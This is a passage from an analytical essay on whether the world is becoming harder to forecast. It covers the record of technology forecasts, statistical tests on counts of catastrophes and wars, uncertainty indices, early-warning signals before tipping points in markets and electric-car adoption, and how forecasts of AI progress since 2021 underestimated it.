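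Most of the jumps came after 1800, when records are also better, but Grace sees no obvious rise in their rate since then, and seven of the nine clear ones since 1900 had happened by 1960. This is mild evidence against the view that decisive leaps are becoming more frequent. However, 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a large jump is a better sign of a regime change in its own field than a run of ordinary forecasting errors is.

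### The record of long-range forecasts

Most technology forecasts predict that people will have a certain device by a certain year, rather than extending a trend line. A few researchers have checked how often such forecasts came true.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) reports how a panel scored 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti 2018) scores 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, taken from sources that included a thriller by an army intelligence officer. It also describes a study that checked 18 predictions about mental health care. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues 2013) compares forecasts made by different methods and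 over different periods. *The track record of futurists seems fine* covers hundreds of predictions that three science fiction writers made in their non-fiction.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations | 33 | Panel judged that it had happened | About 45% |
| Military technology | 20–30 | Working system shown or sold anywhere | 76%, with partial credit |
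| Mental health care | 30 | Happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues, shorter range | 1–10 | Happened close to the stated year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, longer range | 11 or more | Happened close to the stated year | 14% |
| Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke | Mostly 30 or more | Scorers judged it correct | About half |
| Robert Heinlein | Mostly 30 or more | Scorers judged it correct | About 35% |

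The 76% and 14% figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology would exist by 2020, while Fye and colleagues asked when it would arrive. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast counted as right if the event came after seven to thirteen years. Because that window widens with the length of the forecast, the fall from 38% to 14% is a real loss of accuracy. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Events came late about as often as early, so the timing errors were mostly noise, with no general bias to correct.

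Forecasts about information technology were the most accurate in almost every assessment. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. The military forecasts averaged 87% for sensing, computing and electronic warfare, but 65% for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends that were already visible in 1967 and continued, which is what someone who trusts trends would expect.

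The 76% figure needs some discounting. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats. All ten assessors worked for the US Army, and they scored the forecasts about two years before they fell due. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) still reports 76% or better. The list includes both a forecast that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and one that they would not. More importantly, the study counts only what forecasters mentioned, so a technology that nobody predicted does not lower the score. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that such omissions are just as serious as false predictions. They are more serious for black swan arguments, because a forecaster could be right about all 81 items and still miss a technology that decides a war.

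### Forecasts too vague to fail

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed this literature for a grant-making foundation and concluded that it was hard to learn much from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

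The problem with precise forecasts is that some are easy. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 369. The error was only 3%, but the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast rise was about a quarter too large. Few of the old exercises recorded what a simple baseline would have predicted. So although accuracy clearly falls for forecasts further ahead, nobody can work out from these studies where the prediction horizon lies.

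Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities. Kahn and Wiener came close, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that the innovations they listed were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident, since about 45% of the forecasts came true. Measured against those forecasts, the world after 1967 was full of surprises, but most of them were expected technologies, such as human hibernation, that did not arrive. Taleb's definition of a black swan allows for surprises of this kind, but people who count surprises usually forget them.

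People can disagree about similar records because there is so little to compare them against. *The track record of futurists seems fine* calls the three writers mediocre but far from clueless, considering how little effort they put in. The writer Dan Luu examined a different group from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises his verdict as "quite bad". The dispute is largely about how hard the predictions were, since getting half right would be impressive for bold, detailed predictions but poor for safe ones.

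### From costs to consequences

People who trust trends generally concede that a trend in one quantity is little help in predicting what people will do with the technology. Kott and Perconti counted a weapon as available once somebody had built and tested it, even if no army had adopted it, because they thought politics had to be forecast separately. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests something similar about past forecasts. Futurists were much better than educated opinion at judging what would become feasible, though the dates they gave were often too early, and they showed little ability to predict the long-term social consequences.

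Cost trends are an unreliable guide to how much a technology will be used. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated both the price of solar power and its production, while warning that production follows its trend less closely than cost does. If the growth trend continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. The International Energy Agency's optimistic scenario projected that solar would supply 16% of electricity by 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy, so the extrapolation will miss badly, while the agency's scenario now looks too cautious.

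Even a perfect forecast of the size of ships would not have predicted how the Great Eastern would be used. Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. Its owners sold it after years of losses, and in 1866 it laid the second telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which cut the time for a short message from over a week to minutes.

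## Whether a rise in the rate of surprises can be measured

If forecasts are failing more often because a transition is near, recent decades should contain more surprises than earlier ones. People who trust trend lines expect each decade to contain about the number of surprises implied by their error bands. Counting surprises could in principle show who is right. But major surprises are rare, so the counts are small, and better record-keeping could make surprises look more frequent in recent decades even if they aren't.

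### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a forecaster with a fixed set of questions records five surprises in one decade and nine in the next. An increase of 80% looks like a trend. But if the underlying rate has not changed, each of the fourteen surprises was equally likely to fall in either decade. The chance of a rise at least this large is therefore the chance of getting nine or more heads in fourteen coin tosses:

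P = (2,002 + 1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1)/16,384 ≈ 0.21

The top line counts the ways of getting nine or more heads in fourteen tosses. Luck alone would produce such a rise about one time in five, so it doesn't establish that the underlying rate has changed. Luck would produce a rise from four surprises to twelve about 4% of the time, just under the 5% that researchers conventionally require before they rule it out.

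Even that result holds only if the analyst chose the two decades before seeing the data. Someone who notices a run of surprises and then starts the second decade just before it has in effect compared many pairs of decades and kept the most striking one. With ten unrelated pairs, the chance that at least one shows a rise this improbable is about one in three. The test also treats surprises as independent, but a single pandemic can ruin forecasts of air travel, inflation and school attendance in the same month.

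The test can also miss a real change. If the true rate doubled from five a decade to ten, the difference between the two decades' counts would be significant at the 5% level only a little more than a quarter of the time. Finding no significant rise between two decades is therefore very weak evidence that the rate has not risen.

Record-breaking events are even easier to misread. Take 100 independent yearly values from a process that never changes. The first is a record by default, the second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of record highs is

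1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

If a series of yearly values varies randomly with no trend, the chance of a new record high falls to 1% by the hundredth year. Someone who follows 200 such series should still see about two "unprecedented" values that year, and would see more by following more series.

### Better records and longer lists

Counting surprises requires forecasts recorded beforehand, and few people gave probabilities for world events before the late twentieth century. Researchers who want a long series have therefore counted major events, whether or not anyone expected them. Better documentation can make these counts rise even if major events have not become more frequent.

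*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each caused more than 3,000 casualties, 504 of them after 1500. Taken literally, that means about one conflict a year since 1500 and one every 25 years before then. Cirillo and Taleb call the apparent increase illusory and attribute it mainly to missing records, such as those of wars in the Americas before Europeans arrived.

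In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and kept every event that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive when it began. This left 85 events, including 33 wars and 28 famines. The rate of these events appears to rise in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Steinhardt attributes this to changes in reporting, partly because famines show the same rise even though better technology should have made them rarer.

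He also counted catastrophes by decade. Two standard tests for systematic variation in the counts showed no clear pattern between 1500 and 1900, with p-values of 0.36 and 0.26. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance is at work.) The tests leave out the first half of the twentieth century, which had at least sixteen catastrophes.

Reporting may not explain all of the increase between 1850 and 1950. In 1800, when about a billion people were alive, an event had to kill about a million of them to qualify for Steinhardt's list. Cirillo and Taleb think it implausible that historians have missed a war of that size in Europe, Asia or Africa. A famine could more easily have gone unrecorded.

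The counts fell after 1950. Steinhardt lists nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. By the coin-toss test, the probability of a fall that steep is about 0.01. Major wars fell from five to one, for a probability of about 0.11. Better reporting can't produce a fall, but a threshold set as a share of world population can, because 0.1% of humanity was about 1.6 million people in 1900 and more than 6 million in 2000. Steinhardt thinks better food production and storage plausibly explain the drop in famines. If so, the clearest trend in his data is that technology has made famines rarer.

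A fixed threshold has the opposite problem. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* describes EM-DAT as one of the most widely cited disaster databases. EM-DAT includes any disaster that kills at least ten people or affects at least a hundred. The world's population roughly doubled between 1970 and 2019, so a flood that would once have fallen below the threshold may now meet it because more people live in its path.

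The disaster database EM-DAT lists about 25 technological disasters a year for the 1970s, 150 for 1985 to 2000, 300 for the early 2000s and 200 for the 2010s. "Technological" here refers to accidents such as plane crashes, ferry sinkings, oil spills and bridge collapses, not to inventions. Its count of climate-related disasters rose steadily from 1970 and levelled off in the early 2000s, at about the time its compilers began selecting events more systematically. Recorded AI incidents have also jumped since about 2021, but more people now use AI and more are looking for its failures.

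Other kinds of shock have followed different paths. Banking, currency and debt crises were most common between 1987 and 1999. Armed conflicts and terrorist attacks rose steeply after 2005 and have fallen since 2010. Countries increasingly suffered several kinds of shock in the same year between 1970 and 2000, but after 2000 that overlap fell in every region except the Middle East and Africa, where it stayed level. Some writers nevertheless believe that crises increasingly strike together, which they call a "polycrisis". These counts stop in 2019, just before the pandemic, and leave out severity because the figures for deaths and damage are too inconsistent to compare. They also include many events that somebody expected.

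### How long a peace has to last

Large wars between states have been rare since 1945, and many scholars believe the world has become more peaceful. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether this "long peace" could be luck. A later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), gives the details. The data cover 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 deaths, as "large". There were 19 large wars in the 117 years up to 1939 and five in the next 64 years.

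If someone had picked 1940 as the dividing line in advance, the chance of five or fewer of the 24 large wars falling after it would be about 0.10. Clauset instead simulated histories that kept the real starting year of every war but drew its size at random from the sizes of all 95, so that no period was more dangerous than any other. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars. Most of the gap between 0.10 and 0.62 comes from allowing the quiet stretch to fall anywhere in the record, which is reasonable when people noticed the long peace first and tested it afterwards. The burst of ten large wars between 1914 and 1939 looks more unusual, but about 11% of the simulated histories contained one at least as bad.

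Clauset then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars continue at the post-war rate of about one every 13 years, the long peace won't be distinguishable from luck at the 5% level until about 100 years after 2003. Even with no large wars, that date would come only a few decades sooner. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model that included who was fighting, where and why might shorten it. He accepts that how often wars break out and how deadly they are may have changed since 1945, but says the change can't have been dramatic.

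Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from their longer record. Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, and they considered a gap of about sixty years far too short to show a change. At a constant rate of one every 93 years, the chance of going sixty years without such a conflict is e^(−60/93), or about 52%. Scaling old death tolls up to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years, but the chance of going sixty years without one is still about 18%.

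Cirillo and Taleb also looked for a trend since 1500, when the records are better. The times between large conflicts fit the pattern expected of events that occur at random at a constant rate, and the length of one gap did not help predict the next. New record death tolls also appeared to accumulate slowly, as they would if the underlying process had not changed. So Taleb's own data on wars do not support his claim that black swans have had a growing effect since the industrial revolution. Cirillo and Taleb add, however, that people now have the weapons and connections to make a single conflict global, whereas a war in ancient Italy could not hurt anyone in Australia. A new technology can make the worst possible outcome worse long before it affects any count of past events.

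The closest thing to a similar count for technology is AI Impacts' list of sudden jumps in progress. Seven of the list's nine clear jumps since 1900 happened by 1960. If each jump were equally likely to happen before or after that year, the probability of seven or more falling in the earlier period would be about 0.09, so the apparent decline could be luck.

Another approach is to apply Farmer and Lafond's cost model to old price data and count how many later prices fell outside its error band in each decade. This doesn't require forecasts written at the time, and using the same formula throughout keeps the forecaster's skill fixed. It would miss the surprises people care about most, because a technology that nobody has invented has no price history.

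### Indices of uncertainty

Economists have measured people's uncertainty, which is related to surprise, much more often than surprise itself. The World Uncertainty Index tracks how often the word "uncertain" and its variants appear in country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. Ahir, Bloom and Furceri compile the index, and their quarterly figures start in 1990. With all countries weighted equally, it averaged about 11,400 in the 1990s and reached a record of about 56,800 in the third quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it was still about 47,600, more than four times its 1990s average.

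This is the most dramatic rise in any of these series, but it is weak evidence that the world is becoming less predictable, because the index has not reliably risen after surprises. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, it was lower than it had been a year earlier. It fell again in the second quarter of 2020, when governments had closed much of the world economy because of Covid-19. Before 2025, its highest value was in the third quarter of 2016, just after Britain voted to leave the European Union.

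The index also does not appear to follow technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next eighteen months the index fell by almost half, to its lowest level since 2009. The IMF's *Even as Global Uncertainty Surges Economic Sentiment Remains Positive* (2025) connects the recent surge to politics. A version of the index introduced by the IMF, which counts "uncertain" only near words such as "policy", "election" and "government", also reached a record, while the general tone of the reports stayed fairly positive.

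In *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*, Ahir, Bloom and Furceri (2025) compared their index with other measures, which showed a small surge or none. The VIX, which uses option prices to measure how much investors expect American shares to move over the next month, reached 32 in April 2025, a small spike compared with earlier ones. In a monthly survey of almost 1,000 American businesses, uncertainty about future sales roughly doubled between January and May 2020 but had not risen by June 2025. A survey of about 2,500 British businesses showed the same pattern.

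Ahir and colleagues suspect that heavy media coverage of the Trump administration inflates the word counts. They also point out that the other measures cover only the near future and are mostly American, so they could miss longer-term worries elsewhere. Their best guess is that uncertainty has risen, but by less than the word counts suggest. The business surveys are the most useful of the three for testing whether foresight is failing, because firms forecast their own sales and researchers can later compare those forecasts with actual sales.

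Even a perfect index of uncertainty would measure only how unsure people are before an event, so it would not count surprises, which also depend on what happens. If people have learned to expect upheaval, uncertainty could rise while surprises become less common.

### What people notice at the time

Anyone listing major surprises also has to decide which events were major, and such judgments change over time. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even an "ideal chronicler", who knew everything that had happened so far, could not tell which events historians would later consider important, because an event's importance depends on what happens after it.

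In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma, Watts and colleagues tested this argument on 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, about 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time from 22 features, such as secrecy, urgency and whether the sender had marked it for the president or secretary of state.

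The scores were informative. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned events as important as the Iranian Revolution and the second treaty to limit strategic nuclear weapons. But the highest-scoring cables overall were only about four percentage points more likely to enter the official record than the lowest-scoring ones. For 1979, the cutoff that best balanced false alarms against misses picked out 770 cables. Historians later chose 17 of those for the official record, along with 151 that the cutoff had missed.

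The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to stand in for Danto's chronicler, using the text of cables from earlier years and historians' choices among them. The model picked out 200 cables from 1979, of which historians had chosen 27. Another 83 dealt with the same subjects as cables that historians chose, so the count of 27 somewhat understates the model's skill. It still missed 141 of the cables that historians chose. It gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified administrative cable about the State Department's policy of not hiring gay people, which scholars now see as part of the history of gay rights.

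Danto was right that most of what will matter is hard to pick out at the time, but people did much better than chance. About 2% of the cables that the first method picked out proved historic, roughly forty times the rate of about 0.05% among all cables from that year. Most of the cables it picked out were still not historic, because historic cables are so rare.

False alarms of this kind can make the present look unusually eventful. Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the study, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present". In the 1979 test, the method based on contemporary judgements picked out more than four times as many cables as historians eventually chose. That ratio depends on the cutoff and wouldn't carry over directly to inventions. But when people compare the surprises of the past ten years, as journalists describe them now, with those of the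 1970s, as historians describe them, only the older list has been shortened with hindsight. It would be fairer to compare what newspapers called historic in 1975 with what they call historic today.

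## Whether growing variability comes before a transition

Past surprises are too few to show whether the world is becoming less predictable. But researchers have good theoretical reasons to expect some systems to become unstable before a transition, and they can look for this instability in ordinary measurements without deciding what counts as a surprise. Ecologists and climate scientists developed most of this theory to anticipate events such as the collapse of a fish stock. A few people have since tried it on stock markets, and at least one group on a technology.

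### Why systems slow down before they tip

A tipping point is a threshold past which positive feedback carries a system into a different state. A stable system is like a ball in a valley, which rolls back when nudged. If the valley slowly flattens, the ball takes longer to return after each nudge, until the valley disappears and the ball rolls away. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, describe this slower recovery, known as critical slowing down, and two symptoms of it. Successive measurements become more alike (their autocorrelation rises) and spread more widely (their variance rises). In their model of a harvested population, heavier harvesting raised the correlation between successive values from 0.76 to 0.90 and made the standard deviation nearly six times as large.

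The simplest model of this is

y(n+1) = α × y(n) + shock

Here y is the system's distance from its equilibrium and α is the fraction of that distance left one step later. Suppose the shocks are independent and have a variance of 1. The variance V of y must then satisfy V = α²V + 1, so

V = 1/(1 − α²)

As α approaches 1, the variance grows without limit, even though the shocks stay the same size.

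| α | Variance | Steps for half of a shock to fade | Values outside the old error band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 13.5 | 47% |

The last column assumes normally distributed shocks and a forecaster who set a band of two standard deviations when α was 0.5 and never updated it. By the time α reaches 0.9, outcomes fall outside that band about six times as often, so this forecaster is surprised more often before a transition.

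However, it doesn't make forecasts fail sooner. A forecaster who keeps re-estimating α can predict the next value as accurately as ever, because the only unknown is the next shock, whose variance is still 1. Long-range forecasts even improve relative to a baseline of always predicting the average. When α is 0.5, knowing the present value reduces the baseline's error variance by at least a tenth for only one step ahead. At 0.9 it does so for ten steps, and at 0.95 for 22. The prediction horizon therefore gets longer as the tipping point approaches, whereas people who treat a shrinking horizon as a warning expect the opposite.

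Scheffer and colleagues cite controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells that confirmed the slowing. They also cite a study of eight abrupt climate changes, all of which followed a rise in autocorrelation, and brain recordings in which variance rose minutes before an epileptic seizure.

### Transitions without warnings and warnings without transitions

A system can leave its old state without slowing down first. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes tipping caused by a gradual loss of stability from tipping caused by random shocks or by conditions that change too fast. Critical slowing down occurs before the gradual kind. Vinge's hard takeoff, a transition lasting less than 100 hours, would probably be too fast to produce it.

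Gradual tipping can also happen with very little warning. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the signals may appear only very close to the tipping point, and can even have the opposite sign. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes transitions in which the valley gets narrower and steeper beforehand, so variance and autocorrelation both fall.

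Calm can also be misleading in a highly connected network. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) point out in *Anticipating Critical Transitions* that healthy parts of such a network quickly repair damage to their neighbours until the whole network fails at once. Caribbean coral reefs had a record as misleading as that of Taleb's turkey. They had recovered from one storm after another and seemed very resilient, but they collapsed in the 1980s after a disease killed the sea urchins.

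False alarms also have several causes. A drop in temperature can slow a system down even when no tipping point is near, and *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that changes in the shocks themselves can raise both variance and autocorrelation. Kéfi and colleagues (2013) add that slowing down shows only that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, which also happens before smooth, reversible changes. Since variability may rise, fall or stay the same before a transition, anyone who treats a rise as a sign needs a reason to think that the system in question slows down before a transition.

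### Stock market crashes

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, tested the theory on five American and European share indices. They studied the Dow Jones crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They took about four years of daily prices before each crash, removed the long-term trend, and measured the variance and autocorrelation of what was left in a sliding window of 500 trading days. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. The other indices gave broadly similar results, though the statistical support was sometimes weaker.

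If the market had been slowing down, both measures should have risen. Guttal and colleagues think the shocks were getting larger instead. In the simple model, doubling the standard deviation of the shocks while α stays at 0.5 raises the variance from 1.33 to 5.33, almost the same as raising α to 0.9 with the shocks unchanged. Only the autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases. Large enough shocks can cause a crash even when the market is far from a tipping point.

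Growing shocks fit the idea of a less predictable world better than slowing down does, because they make even an up-to-date forecaster's errors larger. They are also a moderately useful warning. In 115 years of Dow prices, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods of strongly rising variability. Nine preceded a crisis, though one of these was matched to a 1983 crisis in Israel, which is a weak match for an American index. The other seven were false alarms. By the dates they list, the signal was on for about 22 of the 115 years. It was on during three of the four major crashes and had ended ten days before the other. Four randomly dated crashes would all coincide with the signal only about once in 700 tries, but the researchers knew the crash dates when they decided what counted as a strong rise.

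The signal is a poor guide to timing. Before the crash of 2000, it began in December 1995, and an investor who sold then would have done badly. The Dow more than doubled before its peak in January 2000, and even at the bottom of the slump that followed, it was well above its 1995 level.

### Electric cars

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, applied the theory directly to a technological transition, the switch from petrol and diesel cars to electric ones. Auto Trader, the largest British website for selling cars, gave them daily figures from 2018 to July 2023 for the share of advert views that went to battery-electric cars. Most of the adverts were for used cars.

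Interest in electric cars, measured by their share of views, jumped five times. The first two jumps were in 2020, when the government announced a ban on new petrol cars and then brought it forward. The others followed a fuel shortage in September 2021 and two rises in fuel prices in 2022. The share fell back each time, but Boulton and colleagues found that it took more than six times as long to fall three quarters of the way to its earlier level after the June 2022 jump as after the November 2020 one. Autocorrelation (p = 0.016) and variance (p < 0.001) also rose over the whole period. They interpret these changes as petrol's hold on the market weakening.

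All three symptoms appear, but each has another possible explanation. Interest may have stayed high longer in 2022 because high fuel prices last for weeks, while an announcement is over in a day. The variance and autocorrelation estimates use a two-year sliding window, so one large spike affects them for two years.

To calculate the p-values, Boulton and colleagues shuffled the detrended daily figures 10,000 times and checked how often equally strong trends arose by chance. A reviewer of the paper, Lennart Baumgärtner, objected that shuffling destroys the connection between one day and the next. Boulton and colleagues replied that this was the purpose. But it means that they compared the real market with one that has no memory, when the question was whether the market's memory was growing. A market with a constant memory would have been a fairer comparison. Boettiger and Hastings (2012),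 in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, had already criticised the use of shuffled data for this reason.

When Boulton and colleagues divided the adverts into price bands, most trends were no longer statistically significant. They still thought interest in cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000 might have tipped in December 2022. The other reviewer, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect an electric-dominated market from a few episodes of slowing down.

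Sales since then look more like steady growth than a sudden switch. Boulton and colleagues cite figures showing that battery cars rose from 0.7% of new sales in 2019 to 16.5% in 2023. Parmar, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Personal preference or system role?*, put their share at 26.2% for the first nine months of 2026, against a government target of 33% for the year. The ratio of battery cars to other new cars more than doubled each year on average up to 2023, but has grown by only about a fifth a year since. If new sales had passed a tipping point around 2023, its growth should not have slowed so much.

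The used market, the study's main subject, has done better. A dealer quoted by Broker News (2026) said it grew 45% in a year and then another 32% in the first quarter of 2026. Dealers still described it as "at a tipping point" that July, more than three years after the proposed date.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that research on tipping points has a weakness similar to the prosecutor's fallacy, because it often starts from systems that are known to have tipped. The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking a low chance that an innocent person matches the evidence for a low chance that a matching person is innocent. For example, in 1968 the Supreme Court of California overturned a conviction that relied on a mathematician's calculation that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of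 matching the description of the culprit.

One study simulated animal populations under conditions that never changed. Each population tended to return to a healthy size, but died out if it fell below a threshold. Of 1,000 populations, 266 collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole, although nothing was pushing the populations towards a tipping point. A population can only reach the threshold through a rapid run of losses, and such a run raises both measures. A researcher who looked only at the 266 would wrongly conclude from these rises that the environment had been deteriorating.

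Each of these populations was still more likely to recover than to die out when the warning appeared, so its later collapse does not show that the warning was right. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that large swings can produce the same pattern whether or not a collapse follows.

The eight climate changes have this weakness because researchers chose them knowing they had happened. Any argument that the decades before the Industrial Revolution were unusually turbulent has the same weakness. The fourteenth century had famine, plague and war, but no industrial revolution followed. The remedy is to include cases where no transition followed. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) compares honey bee colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived, and found that the temperature signals were of no practical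 use for predicting collapse.

The signals are hard to detect even when a tipping point is approaching. In their paper on detection limits, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population in a slowly worsening environment and measured it 40 times. They also fitted models to a laboratory population of water fleas and to an ice-core record of a past glaciation, then used those models to generate artificial data.

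| Data | Collapses caught by rising variance, with 5% false alarms | False alarms needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 81% |
| Glaciation | 5.4% | 93% |

The variance test did no better than chance for the water fleas and the glaciation. Fitting an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point worked much better, catching between 34% and 100% of collapses at the same rate of false alarms. These figures are all best cases, because the artificial data matched the theory.

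If one system in ten is approaching a tipping point, the probability that any given system is approaching one is 10% before a warning. A warning raises that probability to about 36% using the simulated population's figures, but doesn't change it using the water fleas' figures.

### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich who studies financial markets, is more optimistic about predicting extremes. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he defines a dragon king as an event too large to belong even to the fat-tailed distribution that the smaller events follow. He argues that a different mechanism, usually positive feedback, produces such an event and may leave signs beforehand.

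He illustrates the idea with a market that falls by 10% on three successive days. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once in four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, or about once in four million years. Yet many crashes of this size have occurred within a few decades, because one large fall makes another more likely. Dragon kings are therefore visible only to someone who studies whole runs of losses rather than single days.

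Sornette's method for predicting the end of a financial bubble fits this curve to the price p:

ln p(t) = A + B(t* − t)^m + C(t* − t)^m × cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)

The first two terms describe a price that rises faster than exponentially until a critical date t*, when a crash is most likely. The cosine adds swings whose durations shrink by a constant factor from one to the next as t* approaches. Panov assumed the same pattern for the phases of history. The curve has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price records that don't end in a crash.

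In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette says that his group gave warnings before the American housing market peaked in 2006 and before major falls in Chinese shares. *Dragon-kings* (2012) cites a paper, posted in June 2008, that diagnosed a bubble in oil prices. Oil peaked the following month at about $147 a barrel and was below $40 by the end of the year. The oil warning is impressive because it was public beforehand. But successes that a forecaster picks out afterwards cannot show how often the method works, for the same reason that 266 collapsed populations cannot. Measuring that would require a list of every warning, including those after which prices kept rising.

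*Prediction* (2010) disagrees with Taleb less than it suggests when it presents dragon kings as a "frontal refutal" of the idea that black swans dominate most systems. The article treats black swans as the largest events in a power law, which arrive without precursors, whereas Taleb calls extremes from a known power law gray swans. A crash that Sornette predicted could also still be a black swan for everyone else.

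Being an outlier doesn't make something predictable, either. Sornette's first example is Paris, which is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would imply, but knowing this doesn't help forecast the next such outlier. Nuclear weapons were a similar outlier among explosives, and they too depended on positive feedback, in their case a chain reaction. Szilard saw the possibility of a chain reaction in the physics, but the earlier record of explosive power contained no sign of it.

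### What the theory needs from technology

Detecting critical slowing down requires a system that returns to an equilibrium, a driver that changes slowly compared with the system's recovery, and a long series of regular measurements.

Technology as a whole fails the first requirement because it grows. An analyst can subtract the trend and study the remainder, but must then assume that progress returns to its old path after a shock. In Farmer and Lafond's cost model, progress never returns to that path, so α is already 1. A technology that followed this model would always appear to be on the edge of a tipping point, and the spread around its expected path would keep growing, even if no transition were coming.

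Getting enough comparable data is also difficult. With 40 measurements of a simulated population, Boettiger and Hastings detected only a quarter of its collapses from rising variance. Forty annual figures for a technology would cover four decades, during which wars, recessions and changes in record-keeping would also have altered the size of the shocks.

One product displacing another is a better candidate for showing growing variability before a transition. Habits, garages and filling stations helped keep petrol cars' position stable, batteries got cheaper over many years, and websites record interest every day. But Boulton and colleagues point out that a sudden worldwide ban could tip such a market too fast for any signal to appear. Their study covers only one market, and their independent evidence that a car market can tip comes from a different one, in Norway. A stronger test would use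 dozens of markets, including some where the new product failed, and would fix the window, threshold and comparison model before anyone looked at the outcomes.

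## What forecasts of AI progress got wrong, and what that shows

AI is the best current test of whether a technology becomes harder to foresee as a transition approaches. Since 2021, forecasters have put dates and probabilities on AI progress, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### The record since 2021

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a long-running forecast of when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, the system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car. In 2020 the combined estimate was about fifty years away. By early 2025 it was around 2031, almost forty years sooner than forecast in 2020.

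Nobody can score either estimate until such a system exists, but a shift this large in one direction suggests that forecasters reacted too little to each piece of news. If they can tell that next year's evidence will bring their date closer, they should bring it closer now. And when nothing happens, the date should move later, since each year without general AI rules out the earliest possibilities.

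In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If an unforeseen event is one given less than a 5% chance, this was unforeseen for the superforecasters but not for the experts.

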